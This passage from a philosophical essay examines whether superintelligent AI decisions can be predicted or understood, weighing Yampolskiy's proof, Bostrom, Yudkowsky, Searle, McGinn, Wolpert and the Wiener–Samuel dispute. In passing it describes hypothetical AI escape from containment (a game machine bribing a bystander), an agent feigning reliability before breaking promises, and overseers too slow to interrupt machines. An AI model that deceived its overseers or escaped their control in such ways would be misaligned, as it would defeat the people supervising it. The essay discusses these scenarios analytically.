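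Yampolskiy also proposes measuring unpredictability by surprise, and suggests as a rule of thumb that unpredictability is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the agent and the person predicting it. RandomBlue is a counterexample because it plays far worse than Deep Blue, yet its moves surprise you about as much on average if your probabilities are well calibrated.

An agent may be able to act outside a domain that looks small. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of a tic-tac-toe machine that uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. The example is far-fetched, but the rules of a game restrict only the moves that count within the game, so whether an agent can be contained depends on everything it can affect.

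In Arbital's strong form of uncontainability, people wouldn't recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it, like the medieval people with the sketch of an air conditioner. Yampolskiy quotes two arguments for expecting this. The first is that human psychology is complicated, and people have often been surprised by the ways others found to exploit it. The second is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the twentieth, although they had the same kind of brain, and we have little reason to think we are the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. Both seem to be good reasons to expect surprises. But they concern facts that people haven't learned yet, and the second works only because people in the twentieth century learned what those in the tenth didn't know.

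### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy turns the chess argument into a general proof by contradiction. It is only a few sentences long, and with its steps separated it goes as follows:

1. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
2. Suppose that some person could accurately predict its decisions.
3. That person could then make the same decisions.
4. Anyone who can make the same decisions as a superintelligence is as smart as it is.
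5. So that person would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts line 1.

This is the basis for his claim that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what such a system will do.

Line 4 is believable only if "the same decisions" means all of a superintelligence's decisions, or at least all the difficult ones. A person who predicts that a superintelligent driver will stop at a red light hasn't become superintelligent. So the proof shows at most that nobody can predict everything a superintelligence does. It leaves open whether people could predict a tenth of its decisions or nearly all of them. Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge that the proof doesn't rule out imperfect predictions that are precise enough to be useful, and they ask how much predictability would be enough. For safety, the answer presumably depends on whether the decisions people fail to predict are the dangerous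 ones.

Line 4 also depends on what "smart" means. A student who copies a classmate's exam gives the same answers without being as good at the subject. If being smart means producing good decisions by any method, the copier counts as smart, and so does anyone who consults a good enough machine. If it means being able to produce them on one's own, line 4 is false for people who predict by copying. The proof works best when the person predicting relies only on her own mind, but Yampolskiy doesn't state that restriction.

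The proof doesn't rule out predicting *outcomes*. Knowing that Stockfish will beat you doesn't enable you to play like Stockfish, so no contradiction arises. Yampolskiy cites a finding by the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld that some processes can be predicted at a coarser scale even though no shortcut can calculate them in full detail.

His stronger point is that most of the many paths to a desirable state are themselves undesirable. In chess, the path hardly matters, since one way of winning is as good as another. But if the driver reaches the airport on time by driving along the pavement, the passenger's prediction was correct but left out the most important fact about the journey. A prediction based on a goal usually covers only what the goal mentions, so people who care about side effects also need to know something about the steps.

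The proof also doesn't rule out predicting *slowly*. A reader of Arbital asked whether we could find Deep Blue's exact moves by doing all its computations by hand. Suppose a program uses a billion simple steps to choose a move, and a person does one step per second without resting. She gets the answer in about 32 years. If being smart includes being quick, she has matched the program's decision without being as smart as the program, so line 4 fails. If speed doesn't count, she was as smart as the program all along, so line 1 fails. Her answer comes much too late to use in the game. Results about undecidability and computational irreducibility, which Yampolskiy also cites, raise further questions about when such shortcuts or calculations are possible.

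A person doesn't need to be clever to predict a program's decisions with another machine, because they can run a copy of the program on it. In practice, the copy would have to receive everything the original observes, which is easy to arrange for a chess position and very hard for an agent acting in the world.

Finally, Yampolskiy's proof has no bearing on *explaining* decisions afterwards, which he treats as a separate matter. Even if the proof were rigorous, it would establish a version of the weak claim but not the strong one.

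### What people can predict, and how

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, which Yampolskiy quotes at length, Bostrom made bold predictions about superintelligence, reasoning mainly from its goals. He argued that people will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they should be able to influence its values. He expected its technology to be so advanced that those values would determine what the world looks like. He therefore proposed predicting the distant future by listing the values that the most influential people are likely to hold when superintelligence arrives. Under what he called the track hypothesis, he expected the world to settle into a state that contains as much as possible of one of these values.

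He admitted that a person could know which track the world was on and still know rather little. If the dominant value were pleasure, we could predict that matter would gradually be arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. But it might be very hard to calculate which arrangement would do so, and we could not imagine what such intense bliss would feel like. He used this example to show how posthumans might baffle us and still be predictable in many ways.

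Another method relies on *instrumental subgoals*, which are useful for almost any goal an agent might have. Arbital describes people finding a giant alien machine of unknown purpose. If it has metal pipes, they can guess that something needed a stable shape, and if it has superconducting cables, that something needed electrical power delivered efficiently. They might recognise that the machine is well designed without learning what it was for. Arbital concludes that we may sometimes be surer of an agent's strategies than of its goals.

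Bostrom's best-known prediction fits this pattern. He expected a superintelligence to start a wave of colonisation that would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. More matter and energy would help with almost any large project, whether the aim is to produce pleasure or, in his example of a pointless goal, park benches. They wouldn't help an agent that only wanted to finish one crossword and switch itself off. The prediction therefore depends on the agent wanting something it can always have more of. Nobody has seen such a wave arrive from elsewhere, so either superintelligences are rare in our part of the universe or they don't all behave as Bostrom expected.

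Predictions from subgoals can also fail when the agent finds a shortcut. A queen is useful for nearly every way of winning at chess, so the club player expected the program to protect its queen. The program gave it away because it had found a forced mate. A clever agent will usually pursue a goal by the usual means until it sees a better way, and an agent much smarter than we are will see better ways more often.

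Bostrom also mentioned *economic rationality*. He thought that if many independent superintelligences competed, some of their behavior would be predictable in the way that firms' behavior is. For instance, if two of them sold the same kind of energy to the same buyers, neither could charge much more than the other for long. However, he suspected that there might not be several competing agents. The survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy also lists some limits on this method. Even perfectly rational players can be impossible to predict when they are uncertain what their opponents want, because each player's choices influence the others' behavior. And no computer can perfectly forecast an economy whose members know the computer's forecasting program. If a trusted forecaster announces that a price will double tomorrow, traders will buy today, and the price will rise sooner than forecast.

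*Predictability is underrated*, a LessWrong post, suggests that agents might make themselves easier to predict in order to get help from others. Generals try to surprise their enemies, but people who cooperate benefit from being able to plan around one another. A superintelligence that traded with people might therefore keep to a schedule and honour its contracts, and people could predict those actions quite precisely. This is less reassuring if its interest in cooperation is temporary, because an agent that plans to break a promise also benefits from seeming reliable until it does.

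The remaining method is Nielsen's, which is to predict by *exclusion*. Nielsen's examples come from physics, and Yampolskiy quotes another from chemistry, in which even an arbitrarily smart agent should be unable to turn lead into gold using only ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals. Exclusion tells us more when we combine it with other methods. If a superintelligence wants to reach a star 1,000 light years away, we can predict that the trip will take at least 1,000 years, or 2,000 at half the speed of light.

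Nielsen also looked for limits in computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require. One of his examples, Succinct Circuit Value, is the problem of finding the output of a logic circuit from a short description of it. A few pages can describe a circuit with 2<sup>300</sup> components, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any case can be solved by calculating for long enough, but computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve every case efficiently. (Nielsen said they had also proved this for quantum computers, but it is only widely believed.) A superintelligence would face the same limit, though it might be good at finding the easy cases. Nielsen conceded that almost all of the field's most important questions were still unanswered, including whether P equals NP, which roughly means whether every problem whose solutions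 are easy to check is also easy to solve.

Some limits on prediction come from the environment itself. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who observed in 2016 that uncertainty accumulates quickly as people forecast further ahead. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. An error of one part in a million then grows to the size of the thing being forecast in about forty days, and measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only another twenty. If some important systems behave like this, we can predict that a superintelligence won't foresee their distant future either, and that it will probably keep reserves or keep gathering new information.

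But these limits also make an agent's skill a weaker basis for predicting its success. The Elo formula gives a near-certain result because skill decides most chess games between such unequal players. A superintelligence would do no better than anyone else at a fair roulette wheel that it could neither measure nor influence. We can safely predict that it will get what it wants only where the outcome depends mostly on the quality of its decisions.

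### When nobody knows the goal

Most of these predictions assume that people know what the agent wants. Yudkowsky says he can predict the result of Kasparov's game because he knows and understands Kasparov's goals on the chessboard. People can take for granted that tournament players want to win, but they have no such convention to rely on for a superintelligence's goals.

Suppose you are 99% sure that an agent will achieve its goal, but have four equally plausible guesses about what the goal is, each leading to a different outcome. You can then give each outcome a probability of only about 25%. More skill on the agent's part hardly helps you predict the outcome, because going from 99% to 100% sure of its success adds only a quarter of a percentage point to each probability. More skill may even make the future harder to predict. An hour after a bad driver sets off for an unknown destination,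 she will probably still be nearby, while a good driver could be in any town within an hour's drive.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that as AIs become smarter, their exact actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that "they'll reach whatever destination they were steering toward". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that we can know nothing about a smarter mind. It doesn't answer the objection about goals, because it doesn't specify the destination. The book's title predicts a particular outcome, and that prediction needs a separate argument about what the AI would want or about what almost any goal would lead it to do.

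Arbital suggests that if an agent's past actions had consequences we can describe compactly, we might infer that those consequences were its goal and expect its future actions to have similar ones. For example, someone who had never heard of chess might watch Deep Blue win fifty games with quite different moves and guess that its goal was checkmate.

This guess assumes something about the agent's competence. An impossibility result listed by Brcic and Yampolskiy shows that we can't separate an agent's preferences from its method of planning by observing its behavior alone, even if we favor the simplest explanation. An adult who loses to the discouraged seven-year-old may have played badly while trying to win, or she may have lost on purpose with the same moves. We usually decide between these explanations by what we know about adults and children. We would know less about an unfamiliar mind,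 although access to its design or training record might supply some of the missing information.

The goal must also stay the same. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would not change its most fundamental values, and dismissed the idea that a sufficiently intelligent being must rebel and choose a worthier purpose. An agent that wants to make park benches has a reason to keep that goal, since dropping it would result in fewer benches. But this only discourages the agent from deliberately changing its own goal. People could still change the goal by retraining the system, or the system could make a mistake when copying itself. The argument also holds only if the system has one settled goal to begin with. Bostrom accepted that a serious mistake in creating a superintelligence could give it values that nobody intended, and a forecast based on its makers' values would then be wrong from the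 start.

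## Are there thoughts no human could understand, given unlimited time?

Robin Hanson's distinction between general and restricted systems draws on the theory of computation. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time, by following a fixed table of rules. Some of these machines are *universal*, meaning they can imitate, step by step, any other machine whose rule table is written on their tape. A universal machine can therefore carry out any computation that another computer can, given enough time and memory.

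### The universality argument

People can follow rule tables too, and Turing in fact modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper. This suggests a short argument that no thought is beyond us:

1. A universal computer with enough time and memory can run any program that any computer can run.
2. A person with enough paper and patience can do whatever a universal computer does.
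3. Some computer could run any mind's thinking, including a superintelligence's, as a program.
4. So a person with enough paper and patience could carry out every step of any mind's thinking.
5. Anyone who can carry out every step of some thinking can understand it.
6. So a person with enough paper and patience could understand anything that any mind can think.

Turing proved line 1 for his own machines, and nobody has since built a computer that can do anything those machines can't. Line 2 treats people as tireless and immortal, which seems fair when the question is about unlimited time. Line 3 is controversial for human brains, but it is plainly true of a superintelligence that is a program on an ordinary computer. We could print such a program. If it were a neural network with a trillion weights, each written in four characters, it would fill about 1.3 billion pages at 3,000 characters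 a page. A person working through them would find no single step harder than arithmetic.

Sullivan (1996) used the argument in *PHIL*, a November message to a mailing list, against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was predicting superintelligent "Powers" that we could not comprehend. Sullivan accepted that Powers might think faster than we do and that some ideas might be too big for our memories. He compared this to the difference between a computer with 16 megabytes of memory and one with 4 kilobytes. In practice the first can do countless things that the second can't, but both are computers. He saw no evidence that anything differs from us the way a computer differs from a wristwatch, which isn't a computer at all.

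Sullivan also described a picture in Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* of a branching tree that represents all the truths a mechanical procedure could eventually list. A newborn Power might find every branch that humans have explored obvious and quickly explore several more layers, but a broad-minded person with enough time might still be able to follow it. His "very vague thesis", as he called it, was that all undamaged humans and other thinking beings can comprehend the same things. He made an exception for why anything exists, and added that he might never know if he was wrong.

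The science fiction writer Greg Egan gives a similar argument in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). He says that his 1988 Amiga could do anything his 2008 iMac could, apart from responding to events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that "something broadly similar applies to minds", so that with enough patience and a very large notebook we could understand whatever billion-year-old aliens had to tell us. He is right to be cautious, because the theorem is about computers and he extends it to understanding by analogy.

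Egan's argument doesn't extend to earthworms, although one reader of the interview replied that they also have neurons and so should be able to understand us. A system is universal because of how its parts work together, and an earthworm can't follow written instructions. Another reader made the better objection that the chess program Rybka is about 400 Elo points stronger than Chessmaster, even though both run on the same hardware. The hardware could run any chess program, but that doesn't mean Chessmaster can understand what Rybka is doing.

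The physicist David Deutsch uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that people are *universal explainers*, who can explain anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If we lack something that automation couldn't supply, then in Deutsch's view Rees is claiming that the world can't be explained, which amounts to an appeal to the supernatural. Deutsch also guesses that every true AI would be a universal explainer.

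The second half of this reply seems unfair to Rees. "Humans can't explain this" and "this has no explanation" are different claims, and Rees made only the first. Deutsch can treat them as the same only by assuming that whatever can be explained can be explained to us, which is what Rees doubted.

Hanson relied on language and abstract thought more than on running programs. People can define a new word using old ones and then use it to define others, so there seems to be no limit to how many ideas they can reach. Learning concepts this way is closer to what we ordinarily mean by understanding than running a program is, because someone who learns a new concept can go on to use it. But an endless supply of ideas doesn't have to include every idea, just as the even numbers go on forever without including 7.

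### Perceptual Transcends and an Escher print

Sullivan was attacking an idea that Yudkowsky called a *Perceptual Transcend*. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re*, a message of 3 December, distinguished a mind's "semantic primitives", which it takes in at once, from the structures it builds out of them. For a child learning to read, letters are primitives and "cat" is a structure. An adult sees "cat" as a unit and builds sentences. A Perceptual Transcend occurs when *all* of one generation's structures become the next generation's primitives. Everything the earlier generation could comprehend then becomes obvious in retrospect, and everything it could invent becomes obvious. A mind one Perceptual Transcend beyond us would take in all human knowledge at once, as we take in a picture.

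Suppose a mind can attend to seven items at once. If each item is a bundle of seven smaller ones, it is attending to 49, and with five levels in all, it is attending to 7<sup>5</sup>, or 16,807. A Power might simply notice a structure that a person would have to study piece by piece for months.

But the definition doesn't make any of the Power's thoughts impossible for people to understand, because they can unpack a bundle. A child who can't yet see "cat" as a unit can spell it out. Yudkowsky said it was an open question whether anyone could invent a qualitatively new layer of structures, and he admitted he had come up with Perceptual Transcends in about thirty seconds. His main complaint was that our brains would need billions of years of labour to simulate a Power's primitives, which made universality "practically irrelevant". That may well be true, but it would make Sullivan's thesis less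 important rather than false.

Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re*, his first reply to Sullivan, came closer to the question of principle by asking whether a person who had lost her visual cortex, and with it all ability to picture two-dimensional space or even remember seeing, could comprehend an Escher picture. He answered that she could, but only intellectually, as a problem in constraint propagation, which means working out what follows from a set of conditions that must all be true.

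We could describe Escher's print *Ascending and Descending* to the woman. It depicts a staircase around the top of a square building, which hooded figures climb for ever. If the corners are A, B, C and D, we tell her that B is higher than A, C is higher than B, D is higher than C, and A is higher than D. She works out that A would have to be higher than itself, so nobody could build the staircase. She lacks the experience of seeing the picture, but she can now explain it better than many sighted people, who notice only that something is wrong.

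Yudkowsky expected that we would understand some of the Powers' inventions only in this thin way, and only after billions of lifetimes, like someone who traces activity in the visual cortex neuron by neuron. This comparison treats two different cases as alike. The woman with the four inequalities understands *why* the staircase is impossible, while someone tracing neurons may never discover what the neurons are doing. Yudkowsky also told Sullivan that he had a "totally irrefutable" argument that some things are totally incomprehensible, but that it was too early to give it.

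### Can you run a mind without understanding it?

According to line 5 of the universality argument, tracing a mind's neurons is enough to understand its thoughts. The philosopher John Searle published a well-known counterexample in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes and passes back the characters that the rules specify. His answers are so good that the people outside believe they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand any of the questions or answers.

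Searle wanted to show that running a program isn't enough to make a computer understand anything. Many critics replied that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and the notes, does understand Chinese. Both sides agree that the man himself doesn't, and if they are right, line 5 is false. A person might work through all 1.3 billion pages of a superintelligence, arrive at its decision to close a certain bridge, and have no idea why it made that decision.

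She could run the program again and ask it why, and it might give an excellent explanation in plain English. But she would be learning from the explanation, which the machine could have given her without her help, so running the program by hand would have added nothing to her understanding.

Deutsch partly answers this by quoting Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. Einstein did understand his own theories. A participant in the Deutsch discussion explains that Einstein used paper to help his memory and catch mistakes, but the important points ended up in his head, where he could reason further with them. The participant contrasts this with imagining teaching his kindergarten self the symbol-shuffling behind some advanced physics. The child could perform every operation without knowing what it was for. If he forgot a piece, he couldn't work it out again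 and might not notice that it was gone.

Another participant points out that neither computing nor understanding requires the other. The Ackermann function's definition takes only a few lines, but the function grows so fast that A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits. With unlimited time and paper, a person could compute A(5, 5) and still not understand the result. She could also understand why the function grows so quickly without computing any of its larger values.

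Someone who wants to keep the conclusion can replace line 5 with the more plausible claim that whenever a mind has reasons for a decision, there is some explanation of those reasons that a person could learn. This claim is not about running programs, and it no longer follows from anything Turing proved.

Some decision rules have no explanation shorter than themselves. A table that gives a yes or no for each of 1,000 situations can be filled in 2<sup>1000</sup> ways, but there are fewer than 2<sup>990</sup> descriptions shorter than 990 binary digits. So fewer than one table in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten digits. If a mind decided by consulting a typical table, nobody could explain why it answered yes in situation 612 except by pointing to the entry. The mind couldn't either. There is nothing more to understand about the answer, so this isn't a thought that the mind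 understands and we don't.

The question is difficult when reasons depend on one another so heavily that they make sense only to a mind that can consider thousands of them together. A reader of the Egan interview objected that conscious understanding takes a certain amount of working memory. A notebook can store any number of facts, but a person can look at only a few of them at once. People often get around this limit by grouping facts, as adults do when they read words instead of letters, and good teachers spend much of their time finding groupings that help students understand. Nobody knows whether everything can be grouped in a way that humans could understand.

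### McGinn's closed minds

Philosophers argued about this before Sullivan and Yudkowsky did, mostly using consciousness as their example. McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) introduced the term *cognitive closure*. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property or theory. A rat's mind may be closed to properties that a monkey's can grasp, and a monkey's to properties that ours can grasp, such as being an electron, but those properties are still real. McGinn thinks human minds are closed to whatever natural property of the brain makes it conscious.

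He took the idea partly from Noam Chomsky, who distinguished *problems*, which human minds are equipped to solve in principle, from *mysteries*, which we can't solve however hard we work. A problem may still take a thousand years to solve. On this view, closure depends on which concepts a mind can form, not on how much time it has. A person can therefore be closed to a simple fact but open to a theorem whose proof fills a library.

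McGinn describes one way a thought could stay out of a mind's reach forever. David Hume believed that all our ideas are copies of what we have perceived. McGinn says Hume was wrong about people, but that we can imagine a creature for which this is true. It could never form the idea of an atom, so it could never explain the things that atoms explain, though it might notice that those things needed explaining. More time would not help, because the creature could only rearrange copies of what it had perceived.

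McGinn's case that *we* are in this position with consciousness is less convincing. He argues that we can't find the crucial property by introspection, which shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. He also argues that anyone who understood how a bat's brain produces the bat's experiences would have to grasp what those experiences are like, which he believes no human can do. Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of McGinn's book on the subject, replies that McGinn simply assumes this about bats. Dennett also complains that McGinn deduces what a science of consciousness would need without checking whether scientists are developing it.

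Even if McGinn is right about bats, we could still follow a reason without sharing the experience behind it, as Bostrom said of posthumans. Judging the decision might be harder. If a superintelligence replaced a city's parks with machinery because the machinery gave it an experience that humans can't conceive of, we would have trouble saying whether the exchange was worthwhile.

Other writers expect closure for more general reasons. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, summarise several of these before arguing against them. Steven Pinker observes that our ancestors didn't need to understand the universe to have children, so there was no selection pressure for brains that could grasp every truth. Chomsky calls it a truism of biology that human understanding has limits. Jerry Fodor argues that the structure of every finite thinking system restricts what it can represent,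 so there are bound to be thoughts that we are "unequipped to think".

Fodor's argument applies to every finite mind, including any superintelligence that people are likely to build. If he is right, there would be thoughts that such a mind could not think, and some of them might be ordinary human ones. His argument therefore gives us a reason to expect that two very different minds will each be unable to think some thoughts, whichever is smarter.

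### Understanding the question

Dennett also objects to the comparison with a monkey because the monkey can't understand our questions about electrons, let alone the answers: "The monkey isn't baffled, not even a little bit." We do understand the questions about consciousness, and McGinn's book discusses them very well. Dennett therefore challenges McGinn to produce a real creature that definitely understands some question but definitely can't understand the answer.

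This is a good challenge, and it applies to a superintelligence's decisions too, because we can nearly always ask "Why did it do that?" and know what we are asking. Dennett also uses Chomsky's own work on language against him. Chomsky and Fodor both stress that people can understand infinitely many sentences, so Dennett asks why these wouldn't include the sentences that state the solution to the problem of consciousness. This argument isn't decisive, because infinitely many sentences may still leave out the ones we need, just as the even numbers are infinite but leave out the odd ones. But it does put some pressure on Chomsky to say what would prevent us from understanding those sentences if somebody wrote them down.

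Thomas Nagel had already described people who seem to meet Dennett's challenge. In *The View from Nowhere*, which McGinn cites as a defence of properties we can never grasp, Nagel mentions people with a permanent mental age of nine, who can't come to understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. But a nine-year-old can ask why things fall, and be dissatisfied with the answer that they are heavy. Anyone who stays at that level for life would understand the question but never its best answer.

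These people are also a problem for the universality argument. Many nine-year-olds can do long multiplication, which means following rules and writing down intermediate results. A universal machine requires nothing harder, so Nagel's people could carry out every step of a physicist's thinking if they had enough paper. If Nagel is right that they could never understand the physics, they are a counterexample to line 5, and the thoughts they can't have are ones we know about.

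Egan or Sullivan could reply that such people would eventually understand if they lived for a million years and had excellent teachers. (Sullivan could also say that he excluded them by writing "undamaged".) Nobody can test this reply, but it assumes that a pupil who makes no progress in fifty years would make some in a million. That isn't obvious, because each lesson might push out an earlier one.

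Nagel was arguing against Donald Davidson. In a 1974 essay, Davidson attacked the idea that other beings might think in a *conceptual scheme* so foreign that we couldn't translate any of it. He argued that to recognise that a creature is speaking or thinking, we have to find an interpretation on which what it says makes sense and is mostly true by our standards. If every interpretation fails, we have no reason to call its noises a language. A reader of the *Interview with Greg Egan* concludes from this that if aliens are thinking, we can translate them, given enough time.

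Nagel asks us to imagine a world where everyone has a permanent mental age of nine. One of these people might speculate that there are truths none of them could ever understand. He would be right, because relativity would still be true. A follower of Davidson among them who said the idea made no sense would be wrong. We might be in the same position, with some truths that no human could ever understand.

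I find it hard to see how Davidson could avoid this.

Davidson argued mainly against the possibility of a *wholly* untranslatable mind, and a superintelligence wouldn't be one. We could interpret much of what it did, such as playing chess or buying energy, and this is how we would know it was thinking. The strong claim requires only that some of its reasons are beyond us. Davidson also argued that where translation fails in places, we can't cleanly separate a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs. If a superintelligence gave a reason that nobody could make sense of, we might not be able to tell whether it had a concept we lacked or was mistaken.

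### Theories that nobody can picture

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, think that McGinn confuses two kinds of understanding. One is having a true theory of something. The other is finding the theory intuitive once you have it. Since people can have either without the other, there are four possible situations:

| | We find the theory intuitive | We can't make it intuitive |
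|---|---|---|
| **We can reach the true theory** | Much of ordinary science | Quantum mechanics, perhaps |
| **We can't reach the true theory** | We are content with a false one, as people once were with an Earth-centred universe | What McGinn says about consciousness |

McGinn's evidence is mostly that we find the link between mind and brain bewildering. Vlerick and Boudry answer that this is evidence only about our intuitions. Physicists, for example, calculate the behavior of particles very accurately using a theory they also find bewildering.

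Boudry and colleagues illustrate the difference with a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Nobody can picture one, but we can work out how many corners and edges it has. If you drag a cube through a fourth dimension, its 8 corners become 16, with 8 at the start and 8 at the end. The tesseract has 32 edges, with 12 from the cube at the start, 12 from the cube at the end, and 8 traced by the moving corners. So a superintelligence might base a decision on something we could never picture, and we could still follow and check its reasons.

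This isn't enough to defend line 5. Vlerick and Boudry say that understanding in their first sense requires a coherent web of beliefs about a subject. A person with a printout of a trillion weights has no such web. They also concede that they have shown only that McGinn's argument fails, not that human minds are open to everything. Philosophers still disagree about whether it fails. *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (2017), for example, defends McGinn against a different critic, Uriah Kriegel.

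Boudry and colleagues add that McGinn and his allies consider only what a single, unaided brain can do. Our eyes can't detect X-rays, but we don't conclude that X-rays are beyond human perception, because we can record them on film. Writing, mathematics and collaboration similarly extend our thinking. Since we can combine such aids without any obvious limit, Boudry and colleagues think anyone who calls something a permanent mystery should have to show that no possible combination would bring us closer to solving it.

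Nobody could meet that demand, since nobody can survey every possible combination of tools. It is reasonable to ask it of someone who claims to *know* that something is beyond us, but their failure wouldn't show that we can understand everything. Boudry and colleagues also expect that at any limit, science would probably slow down gradually as each advance takes more effort, rather than stop suddenly. If they are right, we might reach a limit and be unable to tell it from a hard problem.

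### Luck and the ceiling

If humans can understand everything, then our species reached the highest possible level of understanding a few tens of thousands of years ago. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, finds this suspicious. He notes that all human mathematics consists of finite strings of symbols, as does human language. Some writers consider it fortunate that our language is so well suited to stating the laws of nature, but Wolpert imagines a cynic doubting that this is luck. An ant that could describe the world only in pheromone trails might also think its language well suited to the world, because it couldn't describe anything the trails left out.

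There is a good answer to the cynic about computation. Even very simple systems can be universal computers. Alex Churchill, Stella Biderman and Austin Herrick found one in the rules of the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. No computer that anyone knows how to build can do more than a universal one, except by being faster or having more memory. So the first species that learned to follow arbitrary written rules would have reached this limit at once, without luck. If understanding has the same kind of limit, as Deutsch believes, humans wouldn't have needed luck to reach that one either. But nobody has proved that it does, and Nagel's nine-year-olds are a reason for doubt, since they seem to have passed the threshold for computing but not the one for understanding physics.

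Wolpert also offers a statistical argument. Every other species that has ever lived on Earth lacked the abilities needed to understand the whole of reality. Under Laplace's law of succession, if all of *n* cases so far have had some property, the probability that the next one has it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With a billion species, the chance that we are the exception is about one in a billion. Wolpert admits that this is crude. It also seems unsound, because every other species has been unable to do algebra, and the same formula would put the chance that humans can do it at about one in a billion.

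Wolpert's most original point is a reply to Dennett, although he doesn't present it as one. A paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, can't conceive of a question, let alone understand ours. Wolpert wonders whether understanding reality requires other mental tools, as basic as questions and answers, that we can't conceive of. If so, the fact that we understand the questions offers little comfort, because asking questions may be the wrong way to understand reality.

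Wolpert suggests some possibilities, such as mathematics with infinitely long proofs, or minds that can do what no ordinary computer can. For example, a computer might consult an "oracle" that determines whether any given program will eventually stop. Turing proved that no ordinary computer can do this for every program. Wolpert observes that we can write about these things only in finite strings of symbols, so we can refer to them but not really understand them. He admits that this limit applies to his own essay. If finite strings leave out most of reality, his argument may leave out whatever would refute it. He compares this to Gödel's theorems, which haven't stopped mathematicians from trusting their proofs.

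Wolpert mainly disputes line 3, the claim that some computer could run any mind's thinking. He may be right that reality contains things that no computer could represent. But a superintelligence on ordinary computer chips would have no better access to them than we do, since its thoughts would also consist of finite strings of symbols. Its decisions could depend on such things only if it built hardware that nobody now knows how to build.

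### What each side has to assume

People who think that nothing is beyond us need more than universality. They also need the replacement for line 5, the claim that whenever there are reasons for a decision, a human pupil could understand some explanation of them. They can support this claim with the strange ideas that people have eventually learned, from negative numbers to curved space. This evidence is real but biased, because an idea that nobody could learn would never have made the list.

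The strong claim requires at least one idea that no teaching, tools or bundling could ever give us, and that matters to something a superintelligence decides. Nobody has produced a convincing example, but we should expect that to be hard, since explaining the idea to us would show that we can understand it. We could look for indirect evidence instead. Psychologists could study whether adults who repeatedly fail to learn some piece of mathematics eventually learn it with much more time and better teaching, or stop improving. A superintelligence could also try to teach us its reasons. If it failed with every pupil for decades while easily teaching other machines, the strong claim would look much more likely, provided we had reason to think it was really trying.

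## Is the obstacle one of principle or of time?

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), answered this question more than thirty years before Vinge's essay. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) granted that we may be able to comprehend the behavior of any machine we can make "sooner or later". But he doubted that this would help much, because comprehension might take longer than the machine needs for its task, and he set no limit on how many years or even generations longer. Similarly, a driver who reacts slowly may fully understand that he should have stopped the car, but only after it has hit the wall.

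### Wiener, Samuel and the deadline

Wiener imagined the owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum production. Unsold bottles pile up and bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped making them six months earlier. The factory isn't hard to understand, but the owner got the information too late. Wiener compared people in this situation to patients with ataxia, who have sound muscles but fall over because they can't sense the position of their bodies. An off switch is also of little use to people who don't know when to press it.

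Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions a second, and its supervisor needs one minute to understand each. In an eight-hour shift the machine makes 28.8 million decisions and she understands 480 of them, or one in 60,000. This is true however simple the decisions are. Wiener stressed that machines can outdo people at a task without being more intelligent in any way, so his argument supports the weak claim about superintelligence but not the strong one.

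Wiener advised that before starting a machine we can't interrupt in time, we should be quite sure that its purpose is the one we really want. That lets us do the work of understanding beforehand, when there is no hurry. His advice is harder to follow when the machine learns, because its strategy may change after we have inspected it. His main evidence was a kind of checkers program that learned from its own games and, he reported, could clearly outplay the person who wrote it after ten to twenty hours of play.

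Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known of these programs, published a refutation in *Science* that September. Pessimists Archive's *The original AI doomer* quotes its central sentence, in which Samuel writes that "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic" and insists, against Wiener, that nothing comes out of a machine that was not put in. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes a longer passage with his reasons. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought that anyone who denied this must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

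Samuel was right that a program's moves follow from its rules, but people often don't know what follows from rules they have written. A dozen lines of code can calculate the digits of pi. Once they are written, the billionth digit the program will print is fixed, but the programmer still doesn't know what it is. Samuel's principle therefore holds for what a program logically implies, but not for what its programmer knows. It also doesn't answer Wiener's point about time, since a programmer who could work out every consequence might need much longer than the machine does.

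Samuel did not change his mind. In comments drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later concern with automation as "almost paranoid" and considered his fears largely unjustified because computers had done so much good. Yet in the same draft he wrote that computers were a million times as fast as the brain, which is the premise Wiener's argument needed.

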